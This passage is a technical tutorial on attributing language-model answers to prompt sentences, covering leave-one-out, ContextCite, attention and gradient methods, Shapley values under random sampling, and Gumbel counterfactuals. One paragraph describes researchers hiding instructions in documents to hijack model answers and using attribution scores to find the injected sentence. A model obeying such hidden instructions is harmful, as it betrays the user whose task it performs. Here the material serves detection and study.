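Scoring many recorded answers instead of one brings the analyst closer to the whole distribution. If the answers are random samples from the original prompt, their average score estimates the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

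KL = Σ P(y | x) log [P(y | x) / P(y | x′)]

The sum runs over all possible answers y, and x′ is again the prompt without the sentence. This divergence also limits the change in the interview rate, because no rate can differ between the two prompts by more than √(KL/2). If the average score is 0.005, the rate changed by at most 5 percentage points. If it is 6, the rate could have changed by any amount or not at all.

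### Removing one sentence at a time

Leave-one-out is the simplest way to score a whole prompt. It takes one forward pass on the full prompt and another for each sentence removed. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) point out in *AttriBoT* that the total computation grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length, since a prompt with twice as many sentences needs twice as many passes, each over twice as much text. This hardly matters for ten sentences, but the Wikipedia articles in one question set used by Cohen-Wang and colleagues had 166 sentences on average and up to 872.

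Deleting a sentence can also change what the remaining sentences mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John. The deleted sentence's score then includes the effect of a false statement that the deletion created.

An alternative is to keep the place and vary what stands in it. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score one token at a time by averaging over every token that could have stood there, each weighted by its probability given the rest of the prompt:

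score = log P(y | x) − log Σₜ P(y | x with t in that place) × P(t | rest of x)

If the application mentions eight years of experience, this method compares it with applications that might say two, five or twelve, which are more natural than an application with a gap in it. But the sum has a term for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, and each term requires the probability of the recorded answer under a different prompt. Whole sentences have far too many possible replacements to list. The method also needs token probabilities for both the prompt and the answer, so in practice the analyst has to run the model. A token scores zero if the rest of the prompt makes it certain, however much the answer depends on it.

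### ContextCite: removing many sentences at random

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced, removes about half the sentences at once and works out the individual scores afterwards.

1. Draw a set of random ablations. Each one keeps or removes every sentence independently, with a probability of one half.
2. Compute the probability p of the recorded answer, or of one statement in it, under each ablation.
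3. Convert each probability to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear surrogate model that predicts the logit as b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing.
5. Use the weights w₁, w₂ and so on as the sentences' scores.

A linear formula for the answer's probability p could predict values below 0 or above 1, so the formula predicts the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which can be any real number. For a long answer, p is so small that 1 − p is practically 1, and the logit is almost the same as the log-probability.

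ContextCite fits the surrogate with LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty sets the weights of unimportant sentences to exactly zero, so the method needs few ablations. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, ContextCite needed only 32 ablations for a text of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression would have needed at least 99, because it would have had 99 unknowns. Two of the sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

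A known result about LASSO explains why so few ablations suffice. When only k of d sentences matter and the ablations are random, the number needed grows in proportion to k log d. Going from 98 sentences to 980 raises log d from 4.6 to 6.9, so for the same k, a text ten times as long needs only about 1.5 times as many ablations. In the summaries and answers that Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked, few sentences changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. When they scored single words instead of sentences, the surrogate predicted the effects of ablations less well, perhaps because an answer depends on many words and the words depend on one another.

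The same 32 passes are used for every statement in the answer, so scoring a second statement takes almost no extra computation. The paper estimates that the method needs 32 times the computing resources of generating the answer. That estimate is probably too high for long answers, because a model scores a finished text faster than it writes one.

Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one sentence from an otherwise complete application, while a ContextCite weight describes the sentence's average effect when about half of the other sentences are missing. The two can differ a lot when sentences matter in combination, such as one that mentions a degree and one that mentions the licence that goes with it. The analyst can test how well ContextCite's linear surrogate fits by setting aside a few ablations and checking whether the surrogate predicts their results.

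The method works well when one sentence dominates the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents to hijack the model's answer, then looked for the sentence with the highest score. For the small model Phi-3-mini, this was the hidden instruction in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 computer-optimised attacks. For Llama-3-8B, it was the hidden instruction in 90 of 91 cases. In one failure, the hidden instruction told the model to mention 10-ball, a form of pool, in a description of a Japanese player. The model did so, but another sentence scored higher because the score covered the whole answer, most of which came from the rest of the document. In another case, the top-scoring sentence was about a protester who had set himself on fire. That sentence made the model refuse to write the summary even without the attack, so its high score was not a mistake.

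A sentence can support the answer and still get a low score. If a document states that Paris is the capital of France and the model already knows this from its training, removing the statement changes nothing. ContextCite looks for sentences that caused the answer, whereas ordinary citations point to sentences that support it. A sentence that contradicts the answer can therefore get a high score if the model misread it.

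### Making leave-one-out cheaper

AttriBoT combines several faster ways to calculate or approximate leave-one-out scores. The first is to reuse values the model has already computed. In the usual kind of language model, the internal values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so removing the eighth sentence of an application leaves the values for the first seven unchanged. Reusing them should halve the computation on average, but Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 times, with no change to the scores beyond rounding.

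The second shortcut scores paragraphs before sentences. In a text of ten paragraphs with five sentences each, the analyst removes each paragraph in turn, keeps only the two with the highest scores, and applies leave-one-out to their ten sentences. This takes 22 passes instead of 51, and half of them are over a text one-fifth as long. The shortcut works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The correlation between that score and that sum was 0.97 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents.

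A smaller model can also do the scoring. Liu and colleagues had smaller Llama models compute the probabilities of the 70-billion-parameter model's answers. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's scores, and the 1-billion-parameter model's scores had a correlation of 0.88. To reduce the error, the small model can select the most promising sentences and the large model can then score them. When the 8-billion-parameter model selected ten sentences, they included 85% of those that stood out when the large model did the scoring.

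Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster in some settings, and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. All the tests used questions whose answers are in the supplied documents. In these tests, most sentences are irrelevant, and any competent model can find the few that contain the answer. A correlation calculated over many sentences with scores near zero also depends heavily on those few. But deciding whether an applicant deserves an interview takes judgement, and a small and a large model may weigh the same sentences differently.

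### How few model calls are enough?

Leave-one-out needs a pass for every part of the prompt, but *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of calls need not grow with the prompt's length. Under an assumption the paper calls stability, its algorithm estimates all the leave-one-out values with an error proportional to ε, using √log(1/ε) / ε calls up to a constant factor. The paper also proves that no algorithm using the same kind of call can do fundamentally better.

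The algorithm gives each part of the prompt a variable w, which is 0 when the part is fully present and 1 when it is gone. Increasing w gradually weakens the model's attention to that part. The log-probability of the recorded answer is then a smooth function of all these variables, and a Taylor series describes it near the full prompt. The series begins with the log-probability under the full prompt and a slope for each variable. Its higher-order terms describe how the slopes change as the variables change, including how the effect of one part depends on another.

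A backward pass, the calculation normally used to train a network, gives the slopes of all the dials at once. There are too many higher-order terms to calculate individually, so the algorithm moves all the dials together in a random direction, records how each slope changes, and combines the results from many random directions into an estimate for each dial. This is the sketch in the paper's title. Where the estimates look least reliable, the algorithm removes that part of the prompt and measures the effect directly.

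Stability requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly. If Tᵣ is the collection of all coefficients of order r, the square root of the sum of their squares must satisfy

‖Tᵣ‖ ≤ α / 4ʳ

where α is a constant that does not grow with the length of the prompt. Each further order has a limit four times smaller than the last, so the algorithm can ignore all but the first few. Because the sum covers the entire prompt, the condition also restricts how many parts can have large effects. It is plausible for a document in which a few passages matter, and less so for an answer that depends on hundreds of small details or on an intricate combination of them.

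The result is mainly theoretical so far. For an error of 0.01 × α with 99% confidence, the constants in the proof imply close to 80,000 calls, so the guarantee would save work only on prompts with more parts than that. Constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, but each call also takes more computation than an ordinary forward pass, and the method needs access to the model's internals. In the paper's experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered a question about twelve short passages, only one of which contained the answer. The researchers measured that passage's effect exactly, then left it in the prompt while they sketched the other eleven. The terms did shrink over the four orders they examined. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that removing the twelve passages one by one might have been faster.

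### When two sentences say the same thing

Even an exact leave-one-out score can miss a fact that decides the answer. Suppose the fourth sentence of an application says that the applicant volunteers at a food bank, and the ninth rephrases it. The recorded answer is the single word "interview", which has a probability of 70%. Removing either sentence leaves the probability at 70% because the other still states the fact, so both sentences score log 0.7 − log 0.7 = 0. Removing both lowers the probability to 20%, and the model then usually rejects the applicant.

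ContextCite does notice the fact, because about a quarter of its ablations remove both sentences. But its linear formula has no way of expressing that either one is enough. If all four combinations are equally common and the LASSO penalty is negligible, each sentence gets a weight of 1.12, half of the total drop in the logit. These are the resulting predictions:

| Food bank sentences in the prompt | Actual probability of "interview" | Surrogate's prediction |
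|---|---|---|
| Both | 70% | 80% |
| One | 70% | 57% |
| Neither | 20% | 30% |

The weights correctly indicate that the food bank matters, but they also indicate that removing one sentence would do considerable damage, when it would do none.

More repetitions make this worse. If five sentences state the same fact, removing one makes a difference only when the other four are also missing. That happens in one ablation out of 16, so each sentence's weight is only a sixteenth of the total drop. Each ablation has a 1/32 chance of removing all five, so there is a 36% chance that none of 32 ablations does, and then the scores don't reflect the fact at all. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that the linear formula would fail when information is repeated.

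AttriBoT's paragraph shortcut has the same weakness. If the two sentences are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs score zero, and the method may discard them before scoring any sentence. If they are in the same paragraph, the method keeps the paragraph but then scores both sentences zero.

Removing every pair of sentences would reveal the duplication, but ten sentences have 45 pairs and 98 sentences have 4,753. It takes fewer tests to group the sentences by the facts they state, using embeddings or a careful reading, and remove each group as a whole. This measures the influence of each fact, which is usually what the employer wants to know, but it doesn't show how to divide the credit between the sentences that state it.

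Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score designed for redundant prompts. Their method, RISE, gives each part credit only for information that the rest of the prompt does not contain. It uses conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing one part helps to predict the model's next token when the other parts are already known:

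Δᵢ = I(part i ; next token | all other parts)

Each final score is Δᵢ divided by the sum of all the Δs. Sengupta and colleagues motivate this with an example in which a traveller asks three people the way to a café. Person A says to go straight for two blocks and turn left, person B repeats this, and person C says to turn right. The traveller turns left, and the paper argues that A should get most of the credit and B and C practically none.

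RISE does not give this result. The paper proves that exact duplicates both score zero, because each adds nothing once the other is known. So A loses all credit along with B, as in leave-one-out. This also conflicts with the paper's claim that adding a redundant part never changes the scores of the original parts, since A's score drops from positive to zero when B repeats A's advice.

Dividing by the sum can make the problem worse. If the two food bank sentences have a Δ of zero and the only other part with any effect is a remark with a Δ of 0.01, the remark gets 100% of the credit. Mutual information measures how strongly two varying quantities are related, so it is zero for a single unchanging prompt, and the analyst has to decide which alternative prompts to include. Sengupta and colleagues report that RISE gives more stable scores than older methods when a prompt contains repetitions.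 However, giving every repeated fact a score of zero would also be very stable, and it would lead an employer to conclude that the food bank had no influence.

### Attention weights

Even 32 passes per answer may be too many for an analyst who has to score thousands of answers. Some methods avoid ablations by using values from inside the model. These methods require a model that the analyst can run and inspect, usually one with openly available weights.

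One source of such values is attention, which a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives all the earlier tokens weights that add up to one. A large weight means the head takes in a lot of information from that token. The obvious approach is to average a token's weights over all heads and treat the result as its influence. In the tests by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, this did almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did badly for Phi-3-mini.

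Heads have different functions, which an average ignores. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, show this with a question about the shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. One head in the nineteenth layer of Phi-3.5-mini put large weights on the distances 27, 21 and 25, while two other heads concentrated on apparently unrelated words. Their method, AT2, therefore learns how much to rely on each head:

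score of sentence i = Σₕ θₕ × aₕ(i)

Here aₕ(i) is the total weight that head h puts on the tokens of sentence i, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θₕ is that head's coefficient. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 coefficients. To learn them, AT2 performs random ablations on a set of training examples and adjusts the coefficients until the scores predict the effects of the ablations. It can then score a new answer from the attention weights alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 matches methods that perform many ablations for every example, with a fraction of the computation.

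AT2 assumes that attention heads that were informative in training are also informative for the new prompt. Coefficients learned from questions about encyclopedia articles may not suit job applications, and another model needs new ones. AT2 also counts only direct attention from answer tokens to a sentence. Information can reach the answer indirectly, for example when tokens in the question at the end of the prompt take in a fact in an early layer and the answer tokens then attend to the question. The learned coefficients can compensate for this only where the indirect path is similar from prompt to prompt. Since the scores are added up in the same way as ContextCite's, they can't show that either of two sentences would be enough on its own.

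### Gradients

The other common source is the gradient, which describes how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. A token enters the network as a long list of numbers, called its embedding, and a backward pass computes how sensitive the output is to each number. Unlike AT2, this method needs no training examples.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, describe a family of such methods. Let y now stand for the list of numbers that the network produces just before it computes the logits, and Jₜ for the table of derivatives of y with respect to the embedding of token t. The influence of token t is

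‖vᵀJₜ‖

where v is a direction that represents the aspect of the output to be explained. The result is the largest shift in that direction that a small change of fixed size to the token could cause. One backward pass gives the scores of all tokens in the prompt. In one example on an ordinary workstation GPU it took 0.027 seconds, less than the forward pass.

For a recorded answer, the natural choice is the direction that raises the logit of the next recorded token, which the paper calls Semantic Scope. But Semantic Scope counts a change that raises every logit by one as influence, even though such a change leaves all the softmax probabilities the same.

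Fisher Scope targets the whole next-token distribution instead. It is not possible to use the gradient of the distance between the old and the new distribution directly, because that distance is zero when nothing has changed and can only grow from there, so its slope at that point is always zero. What distinguishes the tokens is how sharply the distance curves upwards. The Fisher information matrix describes this curvature:

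F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

W is the matrix that turns y into logits, and p is the list of next-token probabilities. Fisher Scope sets v to the direction in which F is largest, which is the direction that changes the distribution most. A change that raises every logit equally has no effect on F, so Fisher Scope avoids the flaw in Semantic Scope. A third version, Temperature Scope, looks for the tokens that make the model more or less certain.

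Fisher Scope is useful when several continuations are equally good, as in a translation with many possible phrasings, but it covers only one next token at a time. When the model is about to write "interview" or "reject", it shows which parts of the prompt affect the balance between the two words, given the reasons the model has already written. It doesn't show how changing the prompt would have changed those reasons.

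In tests on six open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues found that Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope identified influential tokens better than older gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is encouraging because the tests removed tokens entirely, whereas gradients describe only tiny changes. The main weakness is still that a tiny change can have a different effect from removal. For example, if two sentences mention the food bank, slightly changing one of them may do nothing, so both can score close to zero. The score is also the length of a vector, so it is never negative, and the employer can't use it to tell whether a sentence helped or harmed the applicant. Finally, some models attend heavily to the first few tokens of any text, which can give those tokens high scores unrelated to their content.

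### When the service returns only text

All these methods need either the model's internals or its probability for a text that the analyst supplies. When a service returns only text, the analyst can sample new answers and measure how far they are from the recorded one:

score of sentence i = average distance from y to answers without sentence i − average distance from y to answers with the full prompt

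Here y is again the recorded answer, and the distance can be one minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings. The calculation resembles the energy distance that Rauba and colleagues use to score words, but it compares a set of answers with a single recorded answer instead of with another set. In the simplest version, the distance is 1 if two answers make different recommendations and 0 if they agree. Suppose the recorded answer recommends an interview, and deleting the sentence lowers the interview rate from 70% to 55%. The average distance from the recorded answer then rises from 0.30 to 0.45, so the score is 0.15.

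The score depends only on the recommendation if we use this simple distance, or on whichever differences affect the embeddings if we use those instead. Both options bring back sampling noise, so we again need hundreds of runs.

Random ablations, as in ContextCite, reduce the number of runs needed. If every run removes a random half of the ten sentences, each run provides evidence about all of them. With 1,210 runs, about 605 contain any given sentence and 605 do not, which is enough to detect a fall from 70% to 60% after correcting for ten tests. Removing one sentence at a time took about 5,100 runs. However, the result of random ablation is an average over applications with about half of their other sentences missing, and these applications may be less convincing to begin with.

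The analyst can also use an open model as a stand-in to compute the probability of the closed model's answer. AttriBoT's small models worked well as stand-ins for a larger one, but they belonged to the same family and only had to find answers in documents. A closed model may have no closely related open model. The scores also show which sentences make the answer likely under the stand-in, and these may not be the sentences that led the closed model to write it. The stand-in is therefore most useful for choosing which sentences to test. If it picks out two of the ten, the analyst can delete those two, separately and together, and sample the closed model's answers to four prompts, including the original, instead of eleven.

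## Dividing credit with Shapley values when the output is random

Leave-one-out gives both food bank sentences a score of zero, although the interview rate falls from 70% to 20% when both are gone. The Shapley value offers a way to divide that 50-point fall between them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for games in which players form groups, called coalitions, and earn something together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. In a prompt, the players are the sentences, and a coalition S is the set of sentences that the analyst leaves in. Its value v(S) is whatever the analyst wants to explain, such as the interview rate when the model reads only those sentences. With n sentences in total, the score of sentence i is

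φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of sentences in S. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an equivalent description that is easier to picture. Start with no sentences, add them one at a time in a random order, and record how much the value changes when sentence i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders.

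Suppose one sentence of the application mentions a nursing degree and another the licence that goes with it, while the other eight sentences always stay in. The model recommends an interview in 70% of runs when it reads both, and in 40% when it reads only one or neither. Leave-one-out gives each sentence 30 points, or 60 together, although removing both costs only 30. The Shapley value averages over the two possible orders. The degree adds nothing if it arrives first and 30 points if it arrives second:

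φ(degree) = ½ × (40 − 40) + ½ × (70 − 40) = 15 points

The licence also gets 15, and the two scores add up to the actual effect. This property is called efficiency, and it means that the scores of all players sum to v(everything) − v(nothing). Symmetry means that two sentences get equal scores if they add the same amount to every coalition. The null-player axiom means that a sentence gets a score of zero if it never changes a coalition's value. Linearity means that if the analyst adds two value functions, the scores add as well. The Shapley value is the only formula that satisfies all four axioms.

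The formula cannot show how the sentences work together. In each row of this table, the interview rate is 20% with neither of two sentences and 70% with both.

| How the two sentences work | Rate with one of them | Leave-one-out score of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 70% | 0 | 25 |
| Each adds its own share | 45% | 25 | 25 |
| Only the pair helps | 20% | 50 | 25 |

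An applicant deciding whether to cut one sentence needs the leave-one-out column. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that which order of adding parts raises the value fastest can change while every Shapley value stays the same. The paper also notes that efficiency is often unnecessary when an analyst only wants a ranking. ContextCite does not satisfy efficiency, since its weights are closer to the Banzhaf value, which counts all coalitions equally. When five sentences state the same fact, each gets a sixteenth of the total effect under Banzhaf and a fifth under Shapley.

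The scores also depend on how the analyst removes a sentence. The analyst might delete it, replace it with a neutral one, or average over likely replacements, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that such choices can give very different results. The axioms apply to the value function v that the analyst constructs and do not guarantee the corresponding properties for the model itself, a distinction that becomes important when v is random.

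### What randomness breaks

The axioms assume that v(S) is a fixed number. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine what happens when it comes from a language model that may answer differently on every call. For two sentences, written 1 and 2, the scores add up to

φ₁ + φ₂ = ½[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1,2) − v(2)] + ½[v(2) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1,2) − v(1)]

where ∅ is the prompt with neither sentence. The value v(1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does v(2). If they are fixed numbers, they cancel and leave v(1,2) − v(∅), which is the total effect. But suppose the analyst calls the model afresh for every term, counting an interview as 1 and a rejection as 0. If the prompt with sentence 1 leads to an interview on one call and a rejection on the other, half a point is left over, and the sum of the scores is off by 50 percentage points.

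Naudot and colleagues state that symmetry and the null-player axiom still hold under fresh sampling, but only conditionally. If the measured values with and without a sentence happen to be equal in every comparison, the sentence gets zero. They do not claim that such equality is likely. If neither of the two sentences has any influence and the interview rate is 70% in all four coalitions, each sentence still gets a nonzero score about 58% of the time with one call per term.

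The paper compares four methods. The first makes a fresh call for every term of the Shapley formula. The second caches the first result for each coalition and reuses it. The third, a sliding-window method, computes Shapley values among a few neighbouring sentences while keeping all the others in the prompt. It moves the window along one sentence at a time and averages each sentence's scores across windows. The fourth is leave-one-out. The call counts below are for ten sentences and a window of three, and assume that the sliding-window method reuses results within each window and that leave-one-out calls the full prompt only once.

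| Method | Calls | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, fresh calls | 10,240 | no | if measured values are equal | if measured values are equal |
| Shapley, cached | 1,024 | yes | for the stored values | for the stored values |
| Sliding window | 64 | no | no | if measured values are equal |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | no | if measured values are equal | if measured values are equal |

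Naudot and colleagues use a game with four players, a to d, and a window of two to show that the sliding window violates efficiency and symmetry. The value is 1 for the coalition of a and b, 1 for b and c, 2 for all four, and 0 otherwise. Their printed scores, ½, ½, ¼ and 0, do not follow from their algorithm because they leave out the players outside the window. With those players included, the scores are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5. These still violate efficiency, because they add up to 3.25 instead of 2, and symmetry, because a and c get different scores although they contribute equally to every coalition. The window also doesn't help with the food bank sentences, the fourth and ninth in the application. No window of three contains both, so each still gets zero.

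In the paper's experiment, GPT-4.1 mini named the most likely disease for a list of 4 to 10 symptoms at a temperature of 0.2. A coalition's value was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of its answer and the full list's answer. Naudot and colleagues compared each method's scores with those from fresh-call Shapley, their gold standard. The cached version agreed with it most consistently, the agreement of leave-one-out fluctuated with the number of symptoms, and a window of three fell in between. Running time grew exponentially for both full Shapley methods and roughly linearly for the other two.

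This is weak evidence that caching is accurate, because the gold standard is a set of single random draws. At a temperature of 0.2, the draws probably varied little, which would make any two full Shapley calculations agree. The comparison also used cosine similarity between lists of scores, which is high whenever most scores are positive. For example, the scores 3, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 3 rank three symptoms in opposite orders but have a similarity of 0.71.

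### Does caching help?

Naudot and colleagues recommend caching to satisfy the axioms and reduce the number of calls, though they warn that it may make the model look less random than it is. Shah (2026) avoids caching for a related reason in *Causal Agent Replay*, a tool for finding which step made an AI agent fail. The tool estimates Shapley values from random orders and calculates confidence intervals from the spread of the contributions. If the prompt has two sentences and answers are cached, a sentence's contribution can take only two values, however many orders the analyst draws. After 1,000 orders the interval would be very narrow, even though the calculation uses only four answers from the model.

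Caching makes the scores add up to the measured total, but their sum is just as noisy as with fresh calls. If each call has independent noise with variance σ², the sum for two sentences with fresh calls contains eight separate results, each multiplied by ½, so its variance is 8 × ¼ × σ² = 2σ². With caching, everything cancels except v(1,2) − v(∅), which has variance σ² + σ² = 2σ². For yes/no answers with an interview rate of 70%, σ² is 0.21, so the sum has a standard deviation of about 65 percentage points in both cases.

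The tie is specific to two sentences. With ten sentences, the variance of the sum is about 0.46σ² with fresh calls and still 2σ² with caching, but the fresh version makes ten times as many calls. The variance of each individual score is the same under both methods for any number of sentences, because each score uses every coalition exactly once. If the analyst instead uses the 10,240 calls to run each of the 1,024 coalitions ten times, and reuses the averages, the variance of each score falls to a tenth and that of the sum to 0.2σ². Reuse is therefore worthwhile if the analyst reuses an average of several runs and keeps the individual results to calculate the uncertainty.

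### Using expected values

Those averages estimate a fixed quantity. The analyst can define a coalition's value as the model's expected output, which in the job example is the interview rate. All the axioms then hold exactly for the true rates. Covert and Lee (2020) show in *Improving KernelSHAP* that the Shapley values of the expected game equal the average of the Shapley values for each possible outcome of the randomness. Averaging the answers before computing the scores therefore gives the same result as averaging the scores afterwards.

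Heese, Mücke and colleagues (2023), in *Shapley Values with Uncertain Value Functions*, estimate each coalition's value by averaging repeated evaluations, and use the same average wherever that coalition appears. The estimated scores then add up to the difference between the average for the full prompt and the average for the empty one. Naudot and colleagues' claim that repeated sampling does not restore this property, called efficiency, is true only if every appearance of a coalition gets its own set of runs.

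Running each of the four coalitions of the degree and the licence 356 times takes 1,424 runs. An estimated score of 15 points would then have a 95% interval of about 10 to 20. The interval has to be calculated from the variation between runs of the same coalition, which also addresses Shah's objection.

Chen and Guo (2026) report such intervals for a real task in *Shapley in Context*. They had GPT-5.2 rate the risks that companies describe in their annual reports, from 0 to 10, and divided each rating among the report's risk headings. They repeated the calculation 30 times. Silicon Valley Bank's report for 2022, the year before the bank collapsed, received an average rating of 10.0.

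| Risk heading | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.04 | 3.92 to 4.15 |
| Market and liquidity | 2.75 | 2.65 to 2.85 |
| Operational | 1.02 | 0.94 to 1.10 |
| Legal, compliance and regulatory | 1.01 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| Strategic, reputational and other | 0.96 | 0.89 to 1.03 |
| General | 0.22 | 0.20 to 0.25 |

Credit and market risk kept their ranks in every repetition. The three headings with scores near 1 moved by 0.7 to 1.0 places on average, so their order in any single repetition was almost arbitrary.

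The intervals cover only the model's randomness, not the choice of what replaces a missing heading, which can even change the sign of a score. For the shoe company Crocs, Chen and Guo replaced missing headings with the previous year's text instead of leaving them empty, and the heading on the economy scored −0.70. The 2021 text therefore led GPT-5.2 to give a lower risk rating than the text from 2020, when the pandemic was the main concern. The score doesn't show whether the heading lowered the rating compared with leaving it empty. The scale's upper limit also affects the scores. Silicon Valley Bank received the maximum rating of 10, so once a few headings have brought the rating close to that, the others can add little.

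### The cost, and when leave-one-out is enough

Each additional sentence doubles the number of coalitions. Ten sentences have 1,024 coalitions, which would take 364,544 runs at 356 runs each. Fewer runs are enough because each score averages over all the coalitions, which cancels much of the noise. About 15 runs per coalition, or 15,360 in total, give each score an interval of plus or minus 5 points if the results are about as noisy as they are at an interview rate of 70%.

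The analyst can use fewer runs by distributing them unevenly. With equal runs, 86% of the sampling variance in a sentence's score comes from four coalitions: the full prompt, the empty prompt, the prompt without that sentence, and the sentence alone. A ten-sentence prompt has 22 such coalitions across all its sentences. Running those 60 times each and the other 1,002 twice each gives about the same precision with roughly 3,300 runs.

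Twenty sentences have more than a million coalitions, so the analyst has to sample them. Covert and Lee estimate Shapley values by drawing random coalitions and fitting an additive model, much as ContextCite does but with different weights. When the values are random, they evaluate each sampled coalition with one new random draw instead of first estimating its expected value precisely. They also recommend evaluating each sampled coalition together with its complement, the sentences it leaves out. On four tabular datasets, this reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of nine on average. The reduction for prompts would depend on how the sentences interact.

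Leave-one-out is enough for estimating what would happen if one particular sentence were deleted from this application. It also gives the same scores as the Shapley value when every sentence adds a fixed amount regardless of the others. To check whether the sentences' effects depend on each other, the analyst can remove all the sentences of interest together and compare the effect with the sum of their leave-one-out scores. For the degree and the licence, the sum is 60 points and the joint effect is 30. For the food bank sentences, the sum is 0 and the joint effect is 50. If the two figures agree within their uncertainty, leave-one-out is probably adequate, although the effects of a redundant pair and a complementary pair could cancel each other out. If they disagree, the analyst can group the sentences by the facts they state and calculate Shapley values for the groups. Three groups have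 only eight coalitions, and about 180 runs of each, or 1,440 in all, would give intervals of plus or minus 5 points.

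## Asking whether the same run would have ended differently

Interview rates and Shapley values describe what a model does over many runs, but sometimes only one run matters. Suppose the model recommended an interview, and the employer later learns that the sentence about volunteer work was untrue and wants to know whether the model would have recommended this applicant without that sentence. Deleting it lowers the interview rate from 70% to 60%, so a new run without it ends in a rejection 40% of the time, but such a rejection may be due only to the new run's random numbers.

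Changing the prompt and sampling again is an intervention, but the employer's question is about a counterfactual, in which the prompt changes and the original run's random numbers stay the same. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, take this distinction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts causal questions into three levels. The lowest is association. For example, applications that mention volunteer work may get more interviews simply because stronger applicants volunteer more. The next level is intervention, which would show how the interview rate changes when somebody deletes the sentence about volunteer work. Counterfactuals are the highest level because they concern a run that has already happened. Even an analyst who knows the exact interview rate for every possible prompt can't generally answer a counterfactual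 question.

### Adding noise to the logits

The Gumbel-max trick separates the luck of a run from the model's own calculation. Instead of drawing one random number for the whole vocabulary, the software draws one for every token, adds it to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the token t with the largest zₜ + gₜ, where gₜ = −log(−log uₜ)

Here zₜ is the logit divided by the temperature, and uₜ is a random number between 0 and 1. The noise gₜ then follows a Gumbel distribution.

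This procedure gives exactly the softmax probabilities. The largest zₜ − log(−log uₜ) belongs to the token with the smallest value of (−log uₜ) / exp(zₜ). That value behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens exp(zₜ) times per minute on average. If the events are independent, the chance that a particular one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. For token i this is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), the softmax formula.

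If the recommendation is a single token, the analyst can use log-probabilities as the logits, because adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. This is one possible run:

| Token | Noise | Total with the sentence | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| interview | 0.20 | −0.36 + 0.20 = −0.16 | −0.51 + 0.20 = −0.31 |
| reject | 0.80 | −1.20 + 0.80 = −0.40 | −0.92 + 0.80 = −0.12 |

With the sentence, "interview" has the higher total. Without it, the same noise gives "reject", so the sentence made the difference in this run. Across all runs, removing the sentence while reusing the noise turns an interview into a rejection 10% of the time, which is the difference between the 70% and 60% interview rates. It never turns a rejection into an interview. Among the runs that recommended an interview, the share that changes is 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14%.

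### Storing or inferring the noise

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, save the state of the random number generator at each token so the software can recreate the noise later. This takes far less memory than saving one noise value for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Restarting the generator from the original seed is not enough if the analyst changes a word halfway through an answer and regenerates the rest, because the first new token would get the noise that belonged to the first token of the answer.

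If nobody saved the noise, an analyst with access to the logits can infer noise that would have produced the recorded answer. Ravfogel and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Compute the logits at each position of the recorded answer, given the original prompt and the tokens before that position.
2. Draw a total for the recorded token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). This is the winning total.
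3. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, accepting only values below the winning total.
4. Subtract the logits from the totals, which leaves the noise.
5. Generate a new answer under the edited conditions with this noise. If it becomes longer than the original, draw fresh noise for the extra tokens.

Many noise values could have produced the same answer, so the analyst should repeat the procedure and report how often the outcome changes. For the one-token recommendation, about 14% of the repetitions would end in a rejection.

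### Why the two rates allow anything from 14% to 57%

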